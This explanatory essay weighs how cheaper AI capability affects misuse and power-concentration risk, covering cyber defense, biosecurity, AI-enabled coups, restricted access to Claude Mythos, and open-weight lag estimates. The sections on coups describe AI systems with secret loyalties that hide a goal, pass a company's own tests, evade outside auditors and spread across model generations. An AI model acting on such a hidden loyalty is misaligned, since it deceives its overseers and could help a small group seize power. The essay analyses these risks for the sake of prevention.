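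In the middle column, attacker and defender are equally capable in every row, yet the number of usable flaws rises to 25 and then falls to zero. Success therefore depends on the absolute capability of both sides as well as the gap between them. Finding twice as many flaws as the attacker barely helps the defender in the first row, but it removes the danger entirely in the third.

The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. The first assumption favors the defender, because companies keep writing new code, which brings new flaws. The second probably favors the attacker, because similar automated tools may find the same flaws, and the defender can fix any flaw that both sides find. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. They expect defenders to win in the long run if their tools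 can find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, believes this point is near. *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) describes how its engineers used an early version of Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities, which they fixed in a single release. They found no kind of flaw that human experts could find and the model couldn't, and they saw none that the best human researchers couldn't have found. They conclude that Firefox's defects are finite and that defenders can eventually find them all. But the number of flaws found doesn't show how many remain, and Mozilla has a dedicated security team, which many organizations lack. Its engineers also acknowledge that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, in which case new flaws might appear faster than anyone could find them.

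### Why software and biology may differ

Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that are jointly sufficient for offensive-then-defensive scaling, though it could also arise without them. Two of the conditions are that defenders can eventually cover every route an attacker might take, and that fully covering a route stops attacks there. They doubt that missile defense can ever achieve full coverage, and expect growth on both sides to keep favoring the attacker. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 80% of the time, two out of 10 missiles get through on average. If both sides fire ten times as many, 20 get through. The ship could prevent this only by surrounding itself with a wall of interceptors, but they would get in one another's way.

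Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but there are reasons to think biological attacks are also harder to defend against than cyberattacks. A browser has a limited number of flaws, and its developer can send a fix to every user over the internet. Engineered pathogens could take a vast range of forms, and defenders may have to design, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine or drug for each one. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. A long lead in AI could therefore be worth much less against a biological attack than against a cyberattack.

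Some specialists already think biology favors attackers. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarizes a RAND team's view that defenders are ahead only in access to resources, an advantage that may shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who also describes an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology but thinks future technology could shift it. The essay cautions against assigning a single balance to a whole field, since the cost of attack and defense depends on who is fighting and what they want to achieve.

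Biological attacks do require physical steps that cyberattacks mostly don't. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that the attacker must obtain materials, get access to specialized equipment and have practical laboratory skills. Governments can interfere with these steps by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. To prepare for many pathogens at once, Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and developing vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Measures like these may protect against biological attacks better than more capable AI would.

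### From a lead to installed defenses

A better model protects people only after someone has used it to change a real system. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier agrees with Mozilla that the new models favor defenders, but only if defenders can fix their software and get the fixes to users quickly. Delay can be dangerous even for Firefox, because Epoch AI's test showed that an open-weight model can turn published fixes into attacks before users receive the fixes.

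Attackers and defenders also differ in how quickly they can adopt a model. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Helen Toner* (2025), Toner contrasts a teenager who can use a new model almost immediately with the thousands of American infrastructure providers that must work through very old code. She expects a dangerous transition even if AI favors defenders in the long run. The first months of Mythos give this concern some support. Mythos and other new models helped people find flaws faster but did not lead to faster repairs, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026).

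Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) explain in *Beyond Glasswing* why repairs take longer. Developers have to test each fix because a bad one can do serious damage, as in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Hospitals, water utilities and port authorities often have outdated equipment and struggle to hire security staff. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which of these organizations need help first, pay for tools suited to their systems, and send engineers to install them. They compare a buffer without such work to China's Covid-19 lockdowns, which held back the virus for two years but ended in a wave of deaths because too few elderly people had been vaccinated.

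Defenders may not need the best model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used an open-weight model to help defend itself during a breach. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the older example of automated tools that found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools for years, and they became standard equipment for defenders, who had fuller access to the systems they were testing. If the same is true of language models, cheap access will strengthen defense as well as attack, but unevenly, because a hospital can't change its systems as fast as a criminal gang can change its methods.

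### When a longer lead helps with one risk and worsens the other

If misuse also depends on the buffer, a government trying to reduce it has to consider who leads the field. A longer lead over attackers gives defenders more time, but a longer lead over rivals and public institutions gives the leader more power. In the nine-month example, extending the buffer from six months to twelve would eliminate the exposure, but if only one company were at the frontier, it would also have the capability to itself for twice as long.

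The conflict is less severe when several developers share the frontier. Suppose three competing companies reach a dangerous capability in the same month and all keep it from the public for a year. Criminals are a year behind, but none of the three companies is ahead of the other two. A policy can therefore widen the gap between defenders and attackers, which protects against misuse, without widening the gap between the leading company and its nearest competitor, which gives the leader power over the others.

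Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that restricting access separates AI "haves and have-nots" and makes it harder for outsiders to check what developers say about their models. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worry more about the state, estimate that restrictions would delay the spread of a capability by only a few months. They expect that a government determined to enforce the restrictions would end up deciding which models and research anyone could publish.

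Defensive AI can become a source of power. Pilz and colleagues note that it might need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, and that protecting people from manipulation could involve monitoring their private messages. Whoever controlled such a system would have a powerful means of surveillance. Defenses that only one side has can also make attack safer for that side. For example, a state that had vaccinated its population against an engineered virus would have less to fear from releasing it.

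The conflict is weakest for defenses that need no lead in AI. Bernardi and colleagues mention backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid. Both would limit the damage from a cyberattack whether attackers were four months behind the frontier or level with it, without giving the leading developer any advantage over its rivals.

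## The case that power can be seized without a lead over rivals

A head of state who wants to overrule the courts by force needs soldiers willing to obey an illegal order. If robots that obeyed only the head of state had replaced the soldiers, they would carry out the order even if several companies made equally good robots. A coup has to overcome the people and institutions of one country, and few of them develop AI. Coups may therefore depend much less on how far the leading developer is ahead of its rivals than the claim implies.

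In Forethought's report on coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar see "a serious risk" of a coup even if several companies have similarly capable AI, because company executives or senior officials could exploit their positions. They think the danger is significantly higher if one project is alone at the frontier. They are considering AI that surpasses top human experts in fields useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and they acknowledge that the AI of April 2025 fell far short.

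"AI-Enabled Coups" names three developments that would make coups easier: AI workers who are openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. Each requires a different kind of advantage.

### Workers who obey one leader

Even dictators depend on other people to fight, govern and keep the economy running. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Workforces that large have some power over their leaders because they can refuse to cooperate. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that had seized power but returned it to a more democratic government after widespread discontent.

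AI that could do these people's jobs would remove that constraint. Suppose a government needs 100,000 officials, and its ruler can spend $1 billion a year on replacing them. If AI that does one official's job costs $100,000 a year, the ruler can replace 10,000 officials and still needs the cooperation of 90,000. If the cost falls to $10,000, the ruler can replace all 100,000.

An opposition party with the same budget could afford just as many AI workers at either price, so the ruler has gained no lead in capability. But the party's AI workers have no authority to collect taxes or command troops. Davidson similarly told AXRP that outsiders could use AI to analyze a situation and recommend actions, but couldn't install their own software on government-controlled robots. The ruler's advantage comes from political office. To use it, the ruler needs AI with enough absolute capability, at a low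 enough price, to replace the people who might refuse.

Physical work may be slower to automate than office work, but it could also become cheaper. Forethought cites Benjamin Todd's rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Robots would also need much better software before they could replace soldiers.

Davidson believes that openly loyal AI could by itself be enough for a coup. In his example, tension with China leads the United States to deploy military robots in a hurry, and the president insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The president doesn't need a brilliant AI adviser, because the plan is obvious. Davidson thinks such an army would violate the intent of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it.

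However, an AI system's capability doesn't determine whom it obeys. Forethought expects strong pressure to make military and government systems follow the law, and an army of robots that refused illegal orders could block a coup as loyal soldiers do now. Cheaper AI makes this kind of coup possible, but its likelihood depends on what governments buy and what rules they set. Nobody has good evidence about what they will decide. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, by any route, at about 10%, and called the number "very made up."

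### Secret loyalties

A chief executive has no official reason to demand a military's obedience, so an executive who wanted to control military AI would have to hide the AI's true loyalty from the customer. Forethought compares such a system to a spy who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. Because companies use their current models to help build the next ones, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and reach systems that the company never directly compromised.

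Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until an opportunity to act on it arises. But Davidson told AXRP that getting away with a well-hidden loyalty would be very hard with the AI of 2025 because its behavior was too unreliable.

This plan requires an advantage over auditors. A company knows its own tests and can prepare a model to pass them. It doesn't know what tests outsiders will run, but Davidson suggests that the model might pass those too if the outsiders' methods are much less sophisticated than the company's. The advantage also has to last, because someone could invent a better test five years later, run it on a stored copy of the model, and discover the plot.

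Rival developers are among the outsiders best able to conduct such audits. If two companies train their models separately, each can check the other's for hidden loyalties. Davidson also suggests that one company's system could control a military robot while another's could shut it down. He thinks two companies would provide much of the protection that a larger number would.

Buying military AI from a second supplier helps prevent a seizure of power only if that supplier's systems would resist. Davidson estimates that a plotter might succeed with 10% of military AI systems if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. If contracts were divided between two companies, a plotter who controlled one company's systems would have more than that 10%.

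Competition among AI companies makes hidden loyalties easier to find, but it offers less protection against a president who demands loyalty openly. Davidson expects that several competing companies could be in a weak position to bargain with the executive branch. If one refused to supply AI without safeguards, the government could turn to another, so competition might make open loyalty easier to obtain.

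### Exclusive access

Of the three developments, exclusive access depends most clearly on relative capability, because it would give a few people much better AI for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons research than anyone who might stop them. Forethought accepts that if everyone had these capabilities, a small group would find it hard to take over a country, because other people could keep it in check. This supports the claim that power-concentration risk depends on relative capability.

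But Davidson is less confident that exclusive access could produce a coup by itself. When AXRP's host asked him about a head of state with this advantage but no loyal AI in the army or government, he said success was "a lot less clear." The most obvious way to use superior AI would be to ask it how to install loyal systems. Without them, the plotters would have to develop powerful new weapons quickly and with little physical infrastructure, which requires stronger assumptions about what superintelligent AI can do. On this account, a lead is most useful to plotters for obtaining the other two advantages.

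Having several equal developers also doesn't guarantee the protection that comes from wide access, because all of them might keep their best systems from everyone else. Forethought expects companies to withhold dangerous abilities for safety reasons and to release the rest after a delay. Such delays already existed in 2024. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December and still hadn't released it when Forethought published its report the following April. If AI begins to speed up its own development, a delay of a few months could leave public systems much further behind internal ones.

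Access to AI models can also narrow within a company. In early 2025, employees of leading developers could often use new models with few safeguards months before the public received restricted versions. Forethought expects companies to limit employees' access as the models become more dangerous, but doubts that these limits will constrain chief executives. Companies may also use AI to replace many of the employees who would otherwise notice something wrong.

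Suppose two equally capable companies each let 1,000 employees use their best model without restrictions, and each then cuts the number to ten. Neither company has gained on the other, but in each one, 990 people have lost a tool they could have used to check the remaining ten. A company might make this cut to prevent misuse, since any employee with access could leak the model or use it for an attack.

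### Fewer accomplices

Cheap, capable AI could help people plot to seize power even if they had no lead over their rivals. A conspiracy traditionally needs many participants, and any of them may report it. If each recruit has an independent 5% chance of reporting the plot, one with 100 recruits stays secret with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten recruits, the probability rises to about 60%. The increase depends on how many people the AI can replace, so it would be the same even if rivals had better models.

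Seizing power may require only a small force. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers in a coup mainly want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side. A minority can therefore win if everyone comes to expect it to, even when most soldiers privately oppose it. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough in the past when they could keep other forces from intervening.

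Models that can do the work of many skilled hackers make this concern more immediate. A small group might use one to disrupt important services during a political crisis, when officials most need to communicate and coordinate. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, the group would not need a position at a leading developer or that developer's permission.

The same models would help investigators, journalists and the people who run those services, just as they help defenders against other attacks. Outsiders who can disrupt a government still lack the authority and armed force to replace it. Forethought sees the greatest danger in heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, who already have some of both. Cheaper AI doesn't put more people in those positions, but it does give more people access to a model that could help them make a pathogen. For coups, it mainly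 reduces the number of allies each potential plotter needs.

### Three margins

A "lead" usually means one developer's margin over its rivals. Someone trying to seize power may instead need a margin over overseers, such as auditors, courts and legislators, or over the population as a whole. Cheaper AI capability affects these three margins differently.

| Margin | Who is being compared | Effect of cheaper capability |
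|---|---|---|
| Over rival developers | The leading developer and its competitors | None, if they all benefit equally |
| Over overseers | Developers or rulers, and the people who are supposed to check them | Narrows if overseers have good models, staff and access to what they must inspect |
| Over the population | The people who control the best systems, and everyone else | Narrows in quality if developers release their models, but may not narrow in the number of copies each side can run |

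Overseers gain little from cheap AI if they can't inspect the systems they oversee. A regulator with a good open-weight model can read a company's documents faster, but can't examine a model the company refuses to share. If the company also keeps secret its best methods for hiding and detecting a model's loyalties, its advantage over the regulator may grow even as public models improve.

People who can spend more on running a released model can make more use of it. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend and a citizen has $100. If the price of running the model falls tenfold, both can run ten times as many copies, but the ruler can still run ten million times as many as the citizen. Forethought therefore warns that sharing models may not be enough if a few people control most of the computing power needed to get the best results from them. It estimates that an AI company could run millions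 or billions of human-level workers by 2030 if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain.

Citizens can reduce this difference by pooling their money, and they have never needed to match their government's resources to restrain it. Much of their power has come from the government's need for workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Cheap AI can weaken that power by reducing that need, even while it gives every citizen a better model.

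### Who received Claude Mythos

Anthropic deliberately created a capability lead for selected defenders over the rest of the population in April 2026 by giving them Claude Mythos Preview and withholding it from general release. *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The launch group was Anthropic and eleven other organizations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use.

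The restriction reduced the risk of misuse because criminals couldn't simply buy the model. It also allowed one company to choose who could use the model to defend themselves. A bank outside the program couldn't use Mythos to search its own software, however much it was willing to pay. The bank could still benefit from repairs to Windows or Linux, which protect everyone who installs them, but these wouldn't protect software that only the bank used.

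Anthropic gave a competitor better access to the model than it gave most of the institutions that might have to oversee the company. The launch group included Google, which makes the rival Gemini models. The group's named members included no court, legislature or regulator, although Anthropic wrote that it was discussing the model with American officials.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organizations would join the project, subject to requirements the company set. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that a small number of Indian organizations had received the model, but nobody had disclosed which ones.

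The American government then took over part of the decision. An export order shut down some versions of Mythos, Constantin (2026) reported on June 19 in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Some early users, including the network equipment maker Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept the preview version, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. Eight days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore the newer Mythos 5 to trusted defenders, according to Constantin (2026) in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*. A related model, Fable 5, remained restricted.

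The export order changed who could use the model to defend themselves, but not what any developer's AI could do. It was an ordinary use of government power, and neither Anthropic nor the government was trying to stage a coup. Still, it is a mild example of the weak bargaining position Davidson described, because competition among several American companies developing frontier models didn't prevent the government from deciding who could use this one.

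By October, security teams could apply for one of three levels of access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest version of Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit its use in risky areas. Vetted organizations can therefore do more than ordinary Fable users because they have permission, not because of a separate advance in training.

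The price of using Mythos has fallen by about two-thirds. Anthropic originally charged $25 per million tokens of input (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes) and $125 per million tokens of output. Prices for Mythos 5.2 start at $8 and $40. An organization that can't pass the vetting gains nothing from this reduction, so when a developer controls access, a capability can become much cheaper without more people being able to use it.

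Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public institutions might eventually be the best place for such work, which could take some of the choice away from a single company. It also expected capabilities like Mythos's to spread soon beyond developers committed to releasing them safely. If an open-weight model matches them, Anthropic will no longer be able to choose who gets them, and the restriction will stop protecting anyone from attack.

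### Remedies for each margin

The measures that Forethought recommends act on different margins, and some act on none of them.

| What the measure changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Margin over rival developers | Avoid merging developers into one national project; buy military AI from several independent suppliers |
| Margin over overseers | Let auditors inspect models, training data and code; inform legislators from all major parties about new capabilities; protect whistleblowers |
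| Margin over the population | Release tools for strategy and general intellectual work to the public where this is safe |
| Whom AI systems obey | Train them to follow the law; stop any one person from commanding enough military AI for a coup; give humans an off-switch |

The measures in the last row most directly address openly loyal AI workers. Reducing a company's lead wouldn't stop a robot army that already obeyed one person. One difficulty with these measures is that laws are often ambiguous, so someone has to interpret them. Forethought points out that if all AI systems deferred to a committee on how to interpret the law, the committee could stage a coup. Forethought also recommends testing systems on a very large number of unusual cases before governments rely on them.

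Releasing capabilities to the public can reduce the risk of concentrated power while increasing the risk of misuse. Forethought proposes treating each capability separately. It would share strategic advice widely, because it expects little catastrophic misuse, but keep military research restricted and have several government bodies supervise it. It would give hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems and later to others. Project Glasswing resembles this plan, but Forethought would also have several independent parties monitor how the defenders used the tools. It would prioritize securing AI developers, armed forces and the organizations that oversee them.

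Forethought thinks that dangerous capabilities in general pose the greatest coup risk when only one actor has access to them. It prefers to give several trusted groups the same access as a company's executives or the head of state. Ten such groups could check one another without giving millions of people the capability, so this would add much less to misuse risk than a public release.

Combining developers into one project might also reduce misuse risk while increasing power-concentration risk. A single project might protect its models better against theft, but it would eliminate the rivals best able to audit it. Davidson nevertheless told AXRP that a very carefully designed single project could carry less risk of a coup than the lightly regulated companies of 2025. He thought several well-regulated projects would be safer still.

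## How fast capabilities get cheaper and how far followers trail

In the worked example, efficiency rose tenfold a year while the follower stayed two years behind. In reality, the price of reaching a given test score has fallen almost as quickly, by roughly five- to tenfold a year. Real followers are much closer than in the example, with most estimates from 2026 putting the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones.

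### The price of a fixed score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run three standard tests on language models between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on each test, as recorded by Epoch AI, by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. The prices came from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Counting tokens matters because recent models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a model can be cheaper per token and still cost more per question.

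They then estimated the equation

log(price) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × logit(score) + *β*₂ × *t*

Here *t* is time in years, and logit(score) is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The coefficient *β*₂ gives the yearly change in price among models with equal scores. On graduate-level science questions it is about −1.67, and e^1.67 is about 5.3, so the price fell about 5.3-fold a year. The main estimates leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, because a cost-conscious buyer would have had no reason to choose it.

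| Test | Yearly fall in price, all models (90% range) | Yearly fall in price, open-weight models (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold (2.4–11.5) | 4.6-fold (2.2–9.6) |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold (5.3–25.9) | 4.7-fold (1.9–11.3) |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 4.7-fold (0.7–32.2) | No estimate |

The software figure is based on only 13 observations, and its range includes a rise in price. When Gundlach and colleagues put the poor-value models back in, the yearly price declines for the three tests shrink to 3.8-, 7.0- and 1.6-fold.

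The open-weight column helps separate the effect of better technology on prices from that of tougher competition. Anyone with suitable chips can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues put the fall in computing hardware costs at 30% a year, which accounts for a factor of about 1.4. Dividing the open-weight figures by that factor leaves a little over 3, which they attribute to better algorithms, including better training data and distillation. The faster fall for all models, especially in mathematics, suggests that sellers of closed models also cut their profit margins. A cut in margins has an access effect but no performance effect, because customers pay less but the developer can do no more with its own computing power.

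Prices fell fastest for the most capable models. The price dropped 31-fold a year in the highest band of science scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, their prices will fall fastest soon after they first appear.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, from 2025, found that prices fell at a much wider range of rates, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test and the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year, from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024. The price fell most slowly for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on a programming test, from $3.25 to $0.12 in eighteen months. It fell fastest for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months of 2024. The 900-fold figure extrapolates from only those seven months to a full year, and Epoch AI cautioned that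 the steepest recent falls might not persist.

That analysis also compared prices per token without accounting for how many tokens each model used. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the earlier data less than ideal for this reason and estimates that costs fall "very roughly" five- to tenfold a year, the same as Gundlach and colleagues' main result. In one example, the o4-mini model needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to solve 27% of a set of very hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to fivefold over a year.

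The same essay warns that test scores may exaggerate the decline. Many cheap models are distilled, and distilled models tend to do better on standard tests than on unfamiliar work. Models below a certain size may also be unable to handle long, varied tasks, however well developers train them.

AISI has compared prices on hacking tasks, which are a better measure of dangerous ability than science questions or mathematics problems. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, which came out four months later, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model released five months later, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. A 100-million-token attempt on a simulated corporate network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, V4 Pro didn't get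 as far into the network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so the true costs may differ.

### The price of the best score

While old capabilities became cheaper, using the best available model became more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both can happen because each gain at the frontier takes much more computing. If the price of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning.

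Some of the apparent progress in AI reflects higher spending by users. Among the best-value models, the odds of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond rose about 3.7-fold a year, but only about twofold a year when the cost of the test was held constant. Scores on that test leveled off for the best models under a fixed cost limit. Cost made much less difference in mathematics and software, where progress at the frontier was 12% to 14% faster than at constant cost.

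Gundlach and colleagues warn that frontier models may come to be used mainly by people and organizations with large budgets. An individual with $10 to spend can do far more each year, but may fall further behind a company with $10 million.

Leading developers can also sell an older level of capability at about the price followers charge, while keeping control over who uses it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability from OpenAI. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

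### How far open-weight models trail

Several groups have used different methods to estimate how long open-weight models take to catch up. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index and ignores differences that are not statistically significant. Its first estimate of the average gap, published in October 2025, was 7 points on the index. Its second, in May 2026, was 8 points, with a 90% range of 7 to 11 points according to Tech Jack Solutions, a website that summarized the second study.

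CAISI uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability *θ*ᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty *δ*ⱼ, and the model's chance of success is *σ*(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ), where *σ* is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to the observed results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then looks for the American model closest in ability to the follower. It applied the method to DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and again in July, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

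AISI measures only hacking. It gives each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks. The easiest tasks suit a data analyst with little security training, and the hardest suit an expert with more than ten years' experience. AISI also tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers its network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

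The most recent estimates come from the last three months of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, compared GLM-5.3 with older closed models on an index built from cyber tests. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported tests of the newest large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

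| Published | Follower | Skill | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best open-weight models | Overall | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | Best open-weight models | Overall | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months | CAISI |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 93 days | Raschka |
| July 2026 | Open-weight models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months | AISI |
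| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4–7 months | AISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months | CAISI |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | 4–5 months | AISI |

The overall gap didn't shrink in the seven months between Epoch AI's two estimates. It appeared to grow by one month and one point, but that is too small to count as a real widening. If prices kept falling five- to tenfold a year, a fixed score became about 2.6 to 3.8 times cheaper over that period. The estimates show that capability can get much cheaper without followers catching up.

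In cyber skills, followers' lag shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, so falling costs don't guarantee a stable gap. AISI noted in July that its result couldn't show whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large advance that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out that month, fell well short of it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. The two institutes did not give K3's lag in months, and their estimate of its overall cyber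 ability was more uncertain than for other models because it was based only on the Chrome flaws.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, made up much of the difference. Moonshot announced it in October and released the weights in November. On three new simulated networks with stronger defenses, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, although neither completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" but that openly available models had become more capable. People with no access to a leading developer's models could now do more harm, even though that developer was about as far ahead as before. For cyberattacks, this comes close to directly showing absolute capability rising while relative capability stays the same.

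### Why the estimates disagree

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI's set, which it had committed to before seeing any results, included tests that DeepSeek's report didn't.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
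|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics, public) | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software, public) | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking, public) | 71% | 32% |

Developers can train on test questions, deliberately or by accident, only if the questions are public. This could explain V4 Pro's much weaker results on the private software test, but secrecy can't be the only reason for the gap, because it was just as wide on the public hacking test. Difficulty also matters, since both models scored close to perfect on the mathematics test, so it couldn't have revealed a large difference between them.

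On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

A single index can also show a trend that other tests don't. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the gap on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and projected that it would reach zero on December 3, 2026. When he did the same for 18 separate tests, he found that their average gap had stayed almost flat at just under five months, and he traced much of the improvement to coding. On December 3, Raschka still counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as three months behind.

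Indexes also rank the same models differently. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). That same week, Astra was listed as joint first on Epoch AI's index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against using one set of tests for every generation of models, because each test belongs to a particular era. If every new model passes an old test, the gap on that test closes, even if followers are no closer to matching current frontier models on the work those models do.

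Estimates of the lag also differ partly because they treat statistical error differently. Epoch AI's estimate of four months allows for it and would have been six months otherwise. CAISI matches each follower to the model with the closest estimated ability, a stricter comparison that tends to give a longer lag.

The amount of progress in a month also changes, so a lag measured in months can be misleading. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) judged that K3 was at least four months behind and probably six. He thought this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now." Epoch AI's scores are consistent with this. The best score in its May data was 159, for a model from late April, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record of 174 in November for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If the two scores are comparable, the frontier gained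 15 points in under seven months, about as much as it had previously gained in a year. At that pace, a follower four months behind trails by nearly 9 points instead of 5.

### Open models, Chinese models and the second developer

Most of these estimates measure the gap between open-weight and closed models, which can differ from the gap between China and the United States. Many people treat the two as the same because the strongest open-weight models have been Chinese and the strongest closed ones American. But American companies release open-weight models too. On December 3, Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's count, almost twice as far as the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

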